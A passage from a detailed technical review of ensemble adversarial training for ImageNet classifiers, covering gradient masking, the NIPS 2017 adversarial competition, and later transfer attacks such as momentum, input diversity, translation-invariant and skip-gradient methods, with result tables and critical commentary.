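| B | 25% → 8% | 11.6% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| B without input dropout | 23% → 1% | 4.3% | 40.6% | 17.9% |
| C | 25% → 0% | 3.7% | 17.1% | 29.3% |
| D | 49% → 16% | 25.5% | 47.5% | 32.1% |

On MNIST, every network except B with input dropout repeated the ImageNet pattern. Transferred examples did more harm than the network's own FGSM examples, and a random first step made the white-box attack much stronger. On architecture C, even R+FGSM caused fewer errors than examples transferred from B, so a random step does not always undo the masking. Unlike on ImageNet, adversarial training barely changed the gradient norm (0.12 before and 0.11 after, in the early version of the paper), so masking does not require a larger gradient.

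With input dropout, architecture B had no such reversal. FGSM on its own gradient was the most harmful attack in its row, though only by half a point over R+FGSM. Its approximation ratio still fell by a factor of about three, slightly more than v3adv's fall from 19% to 7%. A fall of that size can evidently occur without the other signs of masking, so for v3adv the transferred attacks and the random step are much better evidence than the ratio.

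Tramèr and colleagues presume that input dropout makes the training perturbations more varied, and they compare the effect to training with a randomised single-step attack. Dropout in the network's intermediate layers did not help, which fits this explanation, since the effect seems to depend on changing the input itself. With input dropout, the network learned much more slowly and still had a fairly high error rate under FGSM. Adding input dropout to A, C and D brought only marginal benefits, and the team left it out of the ImageNet experiments because earlier work had found that it significantly reduced accuracy there.

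## What does training on other models' perturbations gain?

In single-step adversarial training, a network trains on perturbations computed from its own weights. Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which takes most of the perturbations from other networks whose weights stay fixed. On ImageNet, this reduced the highest error rate in their tests of transferred attacks by about seven points compared with ordinary single-step adversarial training. It also undid part of the gradient masking.

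### One source per batch

The method needs at least one network that has already finished ordinary training. For each batch, the trainer does the following:

1. It picks a source at random from the pre-trained networks and the network in training.
2. It computes Step-LL perturbations on that source for half of the images, and replaces those images with the altered versions.
3. It computes the loss of the network in training on the mixed batch, and updates that network's weights only.

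If the source is a pre-trained network with weights φ, the perturbation is

δ_φ = −ε · sign(∇ₓJ(φ, x, ℓ))

where ℓ is the class that the source considers least likely. The weights in training, θ, do not appear in this formula. In ordinary single-step training, an update to θ can flip the signs of the input gradient and so produce a weaker perturbation. No update to θ can change δ_φ.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose the source model's loss rises to the right, so its perturbation is always δ = 1. Model B, with its misleading kink around zero, has a loss of 1.8 at δ = 1, the same as model A. The kink therefore no longer lowers the training loss, while the robust model C still has a loss of 0.2.

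Fixed perturbations allow another shortcut. A model with A's loss everywhere except for a narrow dip at δ = 1 would do well in training but remain vulnerable just beside the dip. This would be ordinary overfitting, since the perturbations stay strong and the model is robust only to those. Using several sources should make such overfitting harder, because the model would need a dip for each one.

Training also still rewards gradient masking to some extent, because the network being trained is one of the sources of the perturbations. With two pre-trained networks as the other sources, about a sixth of the training images contain the network's own perturbations, compared with half in v3adv's training.

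Tramèr and colleagues argue that perturbations from another network approximate the inner maximum well because adversarial examples transfer. This overstates how good the approximation is, since transferred perturbations did much less harm to the ordinary ImageNet networks than perturbations from their own gradients. For a network with a masked gradient, however, transferred perturbations are stronger than those from its own gradient.

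### Sources and cost

Tramèr and colleagues trained three ImageNet networks this way. The 3 in "ens3" and the 4 in "ens4" are the number of pre-trained sources plus one, for the network itself.

| Trained network | Architecture | Pre-trained sources |
|---|---|---|
| v3adv-ens3 | Inception v3 | Inception v3, ResNet v2 (50 layers) |
| v3adv-ens4 | Inception v3 | Inception v3, ResNet v2 (50 layers), Inception ResNet v2 |
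| IRv2adv-ens | Inception ResNet v2 | Inception v3, Inception ResNet v2 |

The adversarial examples used for testing came from three networks that were not used in training: Inception v4, a 50-layer ResNet v1 and a 101-layer ResNet v2. These networks are closely related to the models that supplied the training perturbations, and were trained on the same images.

In principle, each batch takes less computation than in ordinary single-step adversarial training. The pre-trained networks never change, so a trainer can compute their gradients for the whole training set in advance. With n sources of perturbations, only about one batch in n then needs a new gradient for the attack. Tramèr and colleagues instead kept all the networks in memory, which forced them to cut the minibatch on each of their 50 machines from 32 images to 16.

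Training also took longer to converge, which they attribute to the smaller batches and harder examples. The two Inception v3 networks needed 450,000 updates, or 280 passes through the data, compared with 150,000 updates and 187 passes for v3adv. The difference was smaller for Inception ResNet v2, which needed 175 passes compared with about 160 for a baseline model.

Vivek and colleagues object that the source models must be trained first, so the total computation grows linearly with their number. That matters on a new dataset, but trained ImageNet networks were already available to download.

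### Error rates under transferred attacks

The test used five attack methods: Step-LL, R+Step-LL, FGSM, iterative FGSM and a version of PGD. Tramèr and colleagues applied each method to the three held-out networks separately and to all three together, which gives 20 attacks. The last column of the table shows the error rate under the most harmful of these for each network. All figures are top-1 error rates, and those under attack are for a budget of 16/256 on 10,000 random test images.

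| Network | Clean | White-box Step-LL | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| v3adv | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| v3adv-ens3 | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| v3adv-ens4 | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| IRv2adv | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| IRv2adv-ens | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Ensemble training lowered the worst transferred error rate from 40.8% to 34.0% or 33.4% on Inception v3, and from 34.5% to 27.0% on Inception ResNet v2. These gains far exceed the sampling error of about half a point. Ordinary single-step adversarial training had already lowered the rate by about ten points on each architecture, so more than half of the total improvement came without perturbations from other models.

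Training on other models' perturbations lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 2.2 points on Inception v3 and 0.4 points on Inception ResNet v2, compared with the single-step versions. Even under the worst of the 20 attacks, the error rate of IRv2adv-ens was only 7.4 points higher than that of the ordinary Inception ResNet v2 on clean images. Top-5 error under the worst attack was also lower for IRv2adv-ens, at 7.9% compared with 11.7% for IRv2adv.

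The FGSM attacks were the most harmful in the suite. Iterative attacks and R+Step-LL transferred less well, and attacking the three held-out networks together was no better than attacking them one at a time. The last column therefore mostly measures resistance to transferred single-step perturbations, which are close to what the networks had trained on. It also covers only attackers who use the same attack on every image. An attacker who could choose the best of the 20 for each image would do at least as much damage.

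The results held when Tramèr and colleagues tried smaller budgets and other held-out networks, and perturbations from v3adv-ens4 did not defeat v3adv-ens3. They originally claimed "strong robustness to black-box attacks", but changed "strong" to "stronger" in April 2020, after newer transfer attacks had produced far higher error rates.

### Decoupling or diversity?

Ensemble training decouples the perturbations from the weights being trained and makes the perturbations more varied. To judge which effect matters more, Tramèr and colleagues compared v3adv-ens3 with v3adv-ens4, which were meant to differ only by one extra source of perturbations.

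The extra source lowered the worst transferred error rate by 0.6 points, which is within sampling error. It raised clean error by the same amount, and white-box Step-LL error by 13.3 points, from 30.0% to 43.3%. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the white-box increase to the network's own perturbations making up only a quarter of its adversarial examples, instead of a third. They conclude that using more diverse source models helps marginally and that the main benefit comes from decoupling the perturbations from the network being trained.

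The comparison shows that a third outside source added little. It does not isolate the effect of decoupling, because going from v3adv to v3adv-ens3 already adds two outside sources, one of them with a different architecture, and also halves the batch size and lengthens training. Tramèr and colleagues ran a cleaner test on MNIST, using a single outside source of the same architecture. For each of four architectures, they compared ordinary FGSM training with training that used either one outside source, a separately trained copy of the same architecture, or three outside sources of different architectures. They then tested each network against 12 transferred attacks at ε = 0.3, made on freshly trained copies of all four architectures.

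| Architecture | Outside sources | White-box FGSM | Worst transferred attack | Average transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 2.2% | 10.8% | 7.7% |
| A | One | 7.0% | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| A | Three | 5.4% | 6.5% | 4.3% |
| B | None | 11.6% | 8.9% | 5.5% |
| B | One | 10.5% | 6.8% | 5.3% |
| B | Three | 14.0% | 8.8% | 5.1% |
| C | None | 3.7% | 29.3% | 18.7% |
| C | One | 1.9% | 17.2% | 10.7% |
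| C | Three | 3.6% | 14.5% | 8.4% |
| D | None | 25.5% | 32.5% | 23.5% |
| D | One | 21.5% | 38.6% | 28.0% |
| D | Three | 29.4% | 29.8% | 15.6% |

On A and C, one outside source produced most of the improvement, as the decoupling account predicts. On D, the fully connected network, one source made results worse, and only the three-source version improved on ordinary FGSM training. D had also stayed closest to linear, so it had the least masking to undo. B, whose input dropout already varied its perturbations, gained little from either version. Decoupling seems to help most where masking was the problem, but diversity can matter a good deal in other networks.

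Later work on larger collections of sources suggests that the kind of source matters more than the number. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) trains a network only on PGD examples transferred from a few public models. Its four sources for CIFAR-10 were each trained in a different way: ordinary training, adversarial training under a maximum-norm budget, adversarial training under a Euclidean budget, and training for resistance to image corruptions such as noise. Using 8, 12 or 24 sources instead raised accuracy under attack by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. Leaving out the Euclidean source lowered accuracy under attack by 28.5 points, and leaving out the corruption-resistant source lowered it by 31.7 points.

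All the outside sources for v3adv-ens3 and v3adv-ens4 were trained in the ordinary way, and the extra one for v3adv-ens4 differed from the others only in architecture. We can therefore learn little from Tramèr and colleagues' result about the kind of diversity that mattered in *PubDef*.

On ImageNet, Sitawarin and colleagues trained a model on attacks from three source models and reached 78.6% clean accuracy, against 80.4% for an undefended model. Its accuracy under the worst of 264 transferred attacks was 63.0%, while the best publicly available adversarially trained network of the same architecture reached 36.2%. They generated the training attacks in advance, which they estimate roughly halves the training time compared with multi-step adversarial training over 50 passes. The defence is for systems that can keep their weights secret, since PGD with access to the weights reduced accuracy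 to 0%.

### How far the masking receded

When fewer of the perturbations in the training set come from the network itself, masking its gradient does less to reduce its training loss. The approximation ratio for Step-LL moved in the expected direction.

| Training | Inception v3 | Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19% | 17% |
| Single-step adversarial | 7% | 8% |
| Ensemble, two outside sources | 13% | 14% |
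| Ensemble, three outside sources | 18% | not trained |

The ratio for v3adv-ens4 is almost back to that of an ordinary network. This doesn't show robustness, because a robust network should have a ratio close to 100%.

Comparing white-box and transferred attacks supports the same conclusion. The strongest transferred attack caused 14.2 points more error on v3adv than the white-box Step-LL attack did. The gap shrank to 4.0 points on v3adv-ens3, and on v3adv-ens4 the white-box attack caused 9.9 points more error, as a white-box attack should. On Inception ResNet v2, the gap fell from 13.1 points to 1.0. These comparisons use one white-box attack and the strongest of 20 transferred ones, so a small gap in favour of transfer is weak evidence of masking.

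Tramèr and colleagues also report that a two-step iterative attack again did more harm than R+Step-LL. This is a real change for Inception v3, because R+Step-LL had done more harm on v3adv. It means less for Inception ResNet v2, where the two-step attack had always been stronger. When they searched for orthogonal harmful directions on v3adv-ens3, they found many for only a small fraction of images, and the odd split they had seen in v3adv was gone.

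Some masking probably survived training on other models' perturbations. Under white-box R+Step-LL, which takes a random step before the gradient step, models trained this way had error rates similar to v3adv's 64.8%, while plain Step-LL caused only 30.0% error on v3adv-ens3. On MNIST, even with three outside sources, architecture C kept a wide gap between its error under its own FGSM examples (3.6%) and under the worst transferred attack (14.5%).

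### What the generalisation bound promises

Tramèr and colleagues back the method with a theorem from domain adaptation, the study of models that learn from data of one kind and then face data of another. Here each kind of data is an attack. Let Q₁, …, Q_k be the attacks in training, each of which draws an image from the dataset and perturbs it using one fixed source, and let Q* be some future attack. Write R̂(h) for the average loss of a model h on its N training examples, and R*(h) for its expected loss under Q*. With probability at least 1 − η, every model h in the family H satisfies

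|R̂(h) − R*(h)| ≤ disc(Q_train, Q*) + 2R_N(H) + O(√(ln(1/η)/N))

In words, the loss under the future attack can exceed the training loss by at most the sum of three terms. R_N(H) is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family can fit random labels on N examples. It and the last term both shrink towards zero as N grows. The discrepancy, disc, does not shrink, because it measures how much the future attack differs from the ones in training:

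disc(Q_train, Q*) = (1/k) Σᵢ max over h₁, h₂ in H of | P_Qᵢ[h₁(x) = h₂(x)] − P_Q*[h₁(x) = h₂(x)] |

The discrepancy for one source is the largest difference, over all pairs of models, between how often the two models agree on images from Qᵢ and how often they agree on images from Q*. These values are then averaged over the sources. If some pair agrees on 90% of the training attack's images and 40% of the future attack's, the discrepancy for that source is at least 0.5. With only one source and the error rate as the loss, a network with 30% error in training could then have 80% error under the future attack without violating the bound, even with unlimited data.

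Tramèr and colleagues explain the condition as requiring that a future attack not be "much stronger", on average, than the training attacks. They add that the discrepancy is small when models rank similarly in robustness under both kinds of attack. The formula is stricter because it takes the maximum over every pair of models in the family, including pairs that no one would train.

For a flexible family, the maximum can reach 1, its largest possible value, and the bound then allows any error rate. Let h₁ be any network, and let h₂ give the same answers as h₁ on images from Qᵢ but different answers on images from Q*. The two agree on 100% of one set and 0% of the other, so the discrepancy is 1. A family contains such a pair if it can distinguish the two attacks' patterns. Such a family is plausible, since networks trained on FGSM examples have learned to predict a class label from the perturbation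 alone.

The theorem is a corollary of a result in *Generalization Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (2013). *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that the divergence term in that result compares images together with their labels, and that the labels of the new data are usually unknown, which makes the bound "quite uninformative in practice". A defender against adversarial examples knows the labels, because the attack leaves them unchanged, but has no examples of an attack that does not exist yet. Once examples are available, measuring the error rate on them is easier than estimating the divergence.

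The theorem also does not fully cover the training procedure. For simplicity, Tramèr and colleagues state it for a network that trains only on perturbations from pre-trained models, and say that it extends easily to the other training data. That seems right for clean images, but the network's own perturbations change with its weights during training, so they do not come from the fixed distribution that the theorem requires.

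How well the method generalises therefore has to be tested by experiment, and the results are mixed. In *PubDef*, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 70.6% under the attacks used in training to 63.0% under the most effective of the other attacks, which suggests that many transfer attacks are more alike than the bound can guarantee.

Vivek and colleagues found a less favourable case on CIFAR-100, using only FGSM. They saved copies of a held-out network at various points in its training, and attacks made on early copies lowered the accuracy of ensemble-trained networks by 15 to 20%. Any black-box attacker could do the same by training a substitute network and stopping early.

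They also attacked each network with earlier copies of itself, which an outsider would not normally have. Training on other models' perturbations made the networks slightly less robust on this test. At ε = 8, the most damaging copy left the ensemble-trained networks with 36% to 37% accuracy, compared with 44% for a network of the same architecture after ordinary FGSM training.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

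When people evaluate a defence they propose, they test it only against the attacks they think of. In 2017, Google Brain organised a public contest at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Independent teams submitted attacks and defences, and the organisers ran them against each other. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules and results. Kurakin and Goodfellow were also among the inventors of ensemble adversarial training, and the contest included IRv2adv-ens as a baseline.

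The organisers collected new photographs that fitted ImageNet's classes, 1,000 for development and 5,000 for the final. For each batch of 100 images, they randomly chose a perturbation budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixel levels. Attack programs had to produce their images without querying the defences. A defence's score was its accuracy averaged over all attacks and images. After the contest, the organisers also computed a worst-case score for each defence, which was its accuracy against the attack that lowered it most.

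IRv2adv-ens finished first of 70 submissions in the first development round with a score of 95.3%, ahead of the runner-up's 89.9%. The images were deliberately easy, and the network classified 97.9% of them correctly without any attack. Tramèr and colleagues then released the network publicly, which let attackers compute perturbations directly using its weights. They report that most of the final submissions built on it.

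The final round had 107 defences and 156 attacks, 145 of which appear to have counted towards the scores. The table shows the top five defences, the one with the best worst-case score, and IRv2adv-ens on its own.

| Rank | Team | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
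| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | IRv2adv-ens alone | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The winner's 95.3% matches IRv2adv-ens's first-round score only by coincidence. Between the rounds, the attacks had improved, the images had changed and IRv2adv-ens's weights had become public, so its fall from 95.3% to 77.3% has several possible causes. The ranking also depended heavily on averaging across attacks, so a defence gained as much from resisting a weak attack as a strong one, whereas a real attacker would use the strongest. The winning defence classified only about one image in eight correctly under the attack that was most effective against it.

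Rafael Moraes's entry randomly perturbed each image before passing it to IRv2adv-ens, and kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every attack. Tramèr and colleagues take this as a sign that defences with ensemble adversarial training did better in the worst case, but the evidence is thin. The winning entry cleaned each image with a trained denoiser and then averaged the outputs of four networks. Two of those networks had also undergone ensemble adversarial training, according to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017). Without preprocessing, IRv2adv-ens had a worst-case accuracy of 1.9%, the lowest in the table.

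That 1.9% is most likely due to the published weights. Dong and colleagues, who won both attack tracks, computed their untargeted perturbations on eight networks at once, including all three ensemble-trained ones. Preprocessing helped because the attackers had not planned for it. The second-placed team randomly resized and padded each image before giving it to IRv2adv-ens, and averaged the predictions over 30 random patterns. This raised the average score from 77.3% to 92.4% with no further training.

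The report by Kurakin and colleagues includes tests in which the fourth-placed entrant, Yerkebulan Berdibekov, measured the two effects separately at ε = 16. Adversarial examples made on seven ordinary networks fooled IRv2adv-ens on 23.8% of images. Examples made on four adversarially trained networks, including IRv2adv-ens itself, fooled it on 94.4%. Smoothing the images with a small median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, cut the second rate to 30.6%. Before the contest ended, other teams had built smoother perturbations that fooled defences with this kind of filter as much as 50% to 60% of the time.

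## How did black-box attacks defeat the ensemble-trained models?

In the final round of the 2017 competition, attackers could use IRv2adv-ens's own weights. Keeping the weights secret would prevent that, but it would not stop transferred attacks, which are computed entirely on other models. The 20 transferred attacks that Tramèr and colleagues tried had little effect on the ensemble-trained networks, but by 2020 such attacks fooled all three networks on more than three-quarters of test images. Attackers who could query a network did not need another model.

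Papers on transfer attacks usually report a success rate, the share of images that the target misclassifies after the attack, and mostly measure it on images that the models classify correctly before the attack. Tramèr and colleagues' error rates also include images that the network misclassifies without an attack. Their strongest transferred attack raised v3adv-ens4's error rate from 24.2% to 33.4%, which corresponds to a success rate of about 12% if every image misclassified before the attack stayed misclassified. The equivalent figures are about 14% for v3adv-ens3 and 9% for IRv2adv-ens.

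### Momentum

A plain iterative attack follows the source model's gradient greedily, so it can end at a local maximum of the loss that other models do not share. Dong and colleagues tried to avoid this in 2017 by adding momentum, a standard technique for training networks. At each step, the attack adds the new gradient to a running total and moves in the direction of that total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

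xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The total g starts at zero. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values stops steps with large gradients from dominating the total. The factor μ sets how quickly old gradients fade. Perturbations transferred best when μ was about 1, and at exactly 1, g is the sum of all the normalized gradients so far. With T steps of size α = ε/T, the perturbation cannot exceed the budget ε.

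Adding momentum to the iterative attack removed much of the trade-off between fooling the source model and fooling other models. At ε = 16, ten steps on Inception v3 fooled that network on 100.0% of images and Inception v4 on 48.8%. The rate on Inception v4 was more than twice that of the plain iterative attack and well above that of FGSM. The ensemble-trained networks were still fairly robust to attacks made on a single ordinary network. Across four such source networks, the highest success rates were 26.1% on v3adv-ens3, 21.7% on v3adv-ens4 and 15.7% on IRv2adv-ens.

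Two measurements support the idea that momentum keeps an attack from overfitting to the source model. As the number of steps grew, the plain attack transferred less well, while the momentum attack remained effective. Successive perturbations also pointed in more similar directions with momentum.

Dong and colleagues also mention a simpler possibility, that steadier steps produce a larger perturbation. With ten steps of 1.6 levels, a pixel value that moves up seven times and down three ends only 6.4 levels from its original value, while FGSM moves every value by the full 16. The plain attack may therefore transfer badly partly because it changes the image less than the limit allows, and the two measurements do not rule this out.

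The attack became much stronger when Dong and colleagues computed it on several source models at once. They averaged the models' logits, the raw class scores, and attacked the result as if it came from a single network:

l(x) = Σₖ wₖ · lₖ(x)

Here lₖ(x) are the logits of source model k, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. A perturbation that fools several models is more likely to exploit a weakness they share. Attacks that averaged logits transferred better than those that averaged probabilities or losses. The table gives success rates at ε = 16, with 20 steps for the iterative attacks. Each target was one of seven networks, and the other six were the sources.

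| Target | FGSM | Plain iterative | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| v3adv-ens3 | 15.4% | 18.6% | 37.6% |
| v3adv-ens4 | 15.0% | 18.7% | 40.3% |
| IRv2adv-ens | 6.4% | 9.9% | 23.3% |

Four of the six sources were ordinary networks: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception ResNet v2 and a 152-layer ResNet v2. The other two were the remaining ensemble-trained networks. The 40.3% on v3adv-ens4 therefore came partly from v3adv-ens3, which has the same architecture and trained on perturbations from two of the same outside networks. Such similar networks were publicly available here, but an attacker might not have one for a private model.

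### Input diversity

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, borrowed another technique from training. Networks overfit less when they train on randomly altered copies of their images, so the researchers randomly altered the image each time the attack computed a gradient:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(T(xₜ), y)) )

With probability p, T enlarges the image from 299 × 299 pixels to a random size of up to 329 × 329, then places it at a random position in a 330 × 330 frame of zeros. Otherwise, T leaves the image unchanged. The attack uses the altered image only to compute the gradient, and adds the perturbation to the original. Rotation and flipping also worked, but resizing and padding transferred best.

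The second-placed defence in the competition applied the same kind of resizing and padding. The defence worked because small transformations often make adversarial examples harmless, which suggests that the adversarial perturbations depend on exact pixel positions. An attack that must work under random resizing cannot rely on such details. Xie and colleagues hypothesise, but had not yet tested, that such an attack finds a whole region of harmful images, and that these regions overlap between networks trained on the same data.

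The table shows their results at ε = 15 with p = 0.5 on 5,000 images that all seven networks classified correctly. The networks were the same seven that Dong and colleagues used, again with six as sources and the seventh as the target.

| Target | Plain iterative | Momentum | Input diversity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v3adv-ens3 | 12.9% | 22.8% | 36.3% | 44.6% |
| v3adv-ens4 | 15.1% | 26.1% | 35.0% | 44.5% |
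| IRv2adv-ens | 8.8% | 15.8% | 30.4% | 39.4% |

On these targets, input diversity helped more than momentum, and combining the two worked best. Even with only the 152-layer ResNet as a source, the combined attack reached success rates of 35.2% on v3adv-ens3, 29.4% on v3adv-ens4 and 19.0% on IRv2adv-ens.

Momentum alone fooled v3adv-ens4 on 26.1% of images here, compared with 40.3% in Dong and colleagues' experiment. The sources were the same and the budgets differed by only one level, but the images and step sizes were different. Comparisons between attacks are therefore much more reliable within a paper than across papers.

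Xie and colleagues' headline result, an average success rate of 73.0% on six models and defences from the competition, is only partly black-box, because three of the six targets, including IRv2adv-ens, were also among the attack's source models. The other three were the top three competition entries, against which the attack succeeded on 20.0%, 69.8% and 64.4% of images at budgets between 4 and 16.

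### Translation invariance

The strongest earlier attacks on the ensemble-trained networks had used other ensemble-trained networks as sources. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) did much better using only ordinary networks.

They started from attention maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence a network's prediction. Ordinary networks had similar maps, while defended ones relied on different parts of the image. A perturbation that concentrates on the regions important to an ordinary network may therefore miss those that matter to a defended one. To make the attack less sensitive to location, the researchers maximised the average loss over slightly shifted copies of the image:

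max over x′ of Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ · J(Tᵢⱼ(x′), y)

Tᵢⱼ shifts the image by i pixels in one direction and j in the other, and wᵢⱼ gives smaller weights to larger shifts. With shifts of up to seven pixels each way, every step would need 15 × 15 = 225 gradients. The attack avoids this by computing one gradient and blurring it:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(W ∗ ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)) )

The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which here replaces each gradient value with a weighted average of its neighbours. W is a 15 × 15 grid of weights that fall off from the centre in a bell shape. Larger grids brought little further gain.

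The argument for this shortcut has a gap. To get the gradient of the loss on a shifted copy, one computes the gradient at the shifted image and then shifts it back. Dong and colleagues assume that the gradient at the shifted image is almost the same as at the original, because convolutional networks respond similarly to an object wherever it appears. If so, shifting that gradient back by different amounts and averaging the results would blur it. But if the loss did not change when the image moved, the gradient would move with the image. Shifting it back would then recover the original gradient each time, and averaging would not blur it. The researchers checked that the loss changes smoothly when the image shifts, but this does not test their assumption about the gradient.

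Blurring must therefore work for another reason, most likely because it makes the perturbation smoother. Some teams in the competition had already used smoother perturbations to get past defences that filtered the image. Dong and colleagues also cite evidence that the gradients of defended models follow the visible content of an image, while those of ordinary models look like noise. Blurring removes much of that noise.

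The table gives success rates at ε = 16 on 1,000 images from the competition, for attacks crafted against four ordinary networks together (Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception ResNet v2 and a 152-layer ResNet v2). These results do not depend on the derivation.

| Attack | v3adv-ens3 | v3adv-ens4 | IRv2adv-ens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.5% | 23.7% | 13.4% |
| FGSM, blurred | 39.1% | 38.8% | 31.6% |
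| Momentum | 50.5% | 48.3% | 32.8% |
| Momentum, blurred | 76.4% | 74.4% | 69.6% |
| Input diversity | 66.0% | 63.3% | 45.9% |
| Input diversity, blurred | 84.8% | 82.7% | 78.0% |

Blurring improved every attack on every target, and it helped most on IRv2adv-ens, which had been the hardest to fool. The final attack in the table also fooled five other defences, including the top three competition entries (among them the winning denoiser), on 79.8% to 83.4% of images. Its average success rate over all eight defences was 82%.

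IRv2adv-ens had trained on single-step perturbations from Inception v3 and Inception ResNet v2, and the attack used both architectures among its sources. Even with Inception ResNet v2 as the only source, blurred input diversity fooled IRv2adv-ens on 59.5% of images. The model's resistance to single-step perturbations from these architectures evidently did not extend to better attacks on the same architectures. The theorem behind ensemble training does not rule out this failure.

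### Gradients through skip connections

The attacks above treat the source network as a black box with a gradient. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, changed how the gradient passes through the network. Their method works on networks such as ResNets, which consist of blocks that add something to their input instead of replacing it:

zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ + fᵢ₊₁(zᵢ)

The term zᵢ passes along a skip connection, while fᵢ₊₁ is the residual module, the part of the block that does the computing. By the chain rule, each block multiplies the gradient by 1 + ∂fᵢ₊₁/∂zᵢ on the way back to the image. Wu and colleagues reduced the contribution of the residual modules with a factor γ between 0 and 1, so the gradient became

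(∂J/∂z_L) · Πᵢ (1 + γ · ∂fᵢ₊₁/∂zᵢ) · (∂z₀/∂x)

where L is the number of blocks. Multiplying out the product gives one term for every route through the network. With three blocks and γ = 0.5, the route through all three residual modules has an eighth of its usual weight, while the route along the three skip connections keeps its full weight. The change requires no extra computation.

The idea came from a small experiment that used an 18-layer ResNet as the source and VGG19, which has no skip connections, as the target. An iterative attack at ε = 16 fooled VGG19 on 52.52% of images with the normal gradient and on 62.10% when the gradient bypassed the last two residual modules. Wu and colleagues believe that skip connections expose low-level information about the image, which different networks use in similar ways.

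They then attacked the ensemble-trained networks at ε = 16 with 20 steps. The table compares attacks generated on one source network, a 152-layer ResNet, with attacks generated on three (34-layer and 152-layer ResNets and DenseNet-201, which has many more skip connections).

| Attack | Sources | v3adv-ens3 | v3adv-ens4 | IRv2adv-ens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | One | 12.5% | 10.7% | 7.0% |
| Skip gradients | One | 31.6% | 27.8% | 20.0% |
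| Translation invariance | One | 45.4% | 45.8% | 38.2% |
| Skip gradients and translation invariance | One | 52.6% | 52.8% | 44.0% |
| PGD | Three | 37.6% | 32.7% | 23.5% |
| Skip gradients | Three | 66.1% | 62.2% | 51.2% |
| Translation invariance | Three | 75.0% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
| Skip gradients and translation invariance | Three | 87.7% | 85.1% | 77.8% |

The final attack left IRv2adv-ens with only 22% accuracy. Skip gradients account for only part of this, since they left it with about 49% on their own, while translation invariance alone left it with 34%. The combined result nearly matches the 78.0% success rate from 2019, although that attack used four sources and different images. More notably, none of the new attack's sources belonged to the Inception family, so the attacker did not need a network resembling the target.

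Wu and colleagues chose images that the source networks classified correctly, so their success rates may include images that the target would have misclassified anyway. The effect must be small, since PGD on a single source produced an error rate of only 7.0% on IRv2adv-ens.

In their results, blurring the gradient helped mainly against defended networks. With DenseNet-201 as the only source, it raised the success rate on v3adv-ens4 from 15.3% to 42.0%. The rate rose only from 36.0% to 39.1% on the ordinary Inception v3, and it fell from 57.6% to 54.9% on VGG19.

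### A source with multi-step adversarial training

A better source model can strengthen a black-box attack as much as a better attack method can. *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, a 2018 paper that Kurakin and Goodfellow co-wrote, describes an attack on an ensemble-trained Inception v3 that needs neither momentum nor altered images. The source model was another Inception v3, trained on PGD examples with an added penalty for giving different logits to clean and attacked versions of an image.

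The most harmful attack was a plain iterative one aimed at a random class, with a maximum perturbation of 16/255 and at most ten steps. It reduced the target's accuracy to 47.1%, compared with 66.6% under Tramèr and colleagues' worst transferred attack. The 66.6% figure matches v3adv-ens4. Excluding the images that this network misclassifies without any attack, the success rate was about 38%. The momentum attack had needed six source models to reach 40.3%.

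According to the paper, the attacks succeeded because perturbations transfer better from sources with multi-step adversarial training. It cites Mądry and colleagues, who generally found better transfer from adversarially trained models. Single-step training, by contrast, had made v3adv a worse source than the ordinary Inception v3. Gradient masking could explain the difference, since multi-step training gives a network a more useful gradient.

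However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of multi-step training, because the source also had the logit penalty, and it shared the target's architecture, unlike the held-out networks in Tramèr and colleagues' tests. An attack from an Inception v3 trained on PGD examples without the penalty would help separate these explanations. The paper nevertheless recommends using sources with multi-step adversarial training in any black-box test on ImageNet.

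### What was left of the 2016 premise

Iterative attacks that used momentum, input diversity or blurring transferred far better than FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues had concluded that the attacks hardest to resist through adversarial training were also the least likely to transfer, but this was true of the plain iterative attacks they tested, each of which used one ordinary source model.

Even plain iterative attacks transferred well under other conditions. When Dong and colleagues attacked Inception v4, Inception ResNet v2 and a 152-layer ResNet together in 2017, the plain iterative attack fooled the held-out Inception v3 on 72.1% of images, compared with 45.7% for FGSM. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, PGD on just one network, DenseNet-201, transferred better than FGSM to all six other undefended networks. The attack from the logit-pairing model was also plain and iterative.

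Tramèr and colleagues tested iterative attacks on several sources but found FGSM more harmful. One possible reason is that the plain iterative attack has only a small advantage over FGSM on ensemble-trained targets. The advantage was less than four points in Dong and colleagues' six-source experiment, so choosing different sources or combining them differently could have reversed it.

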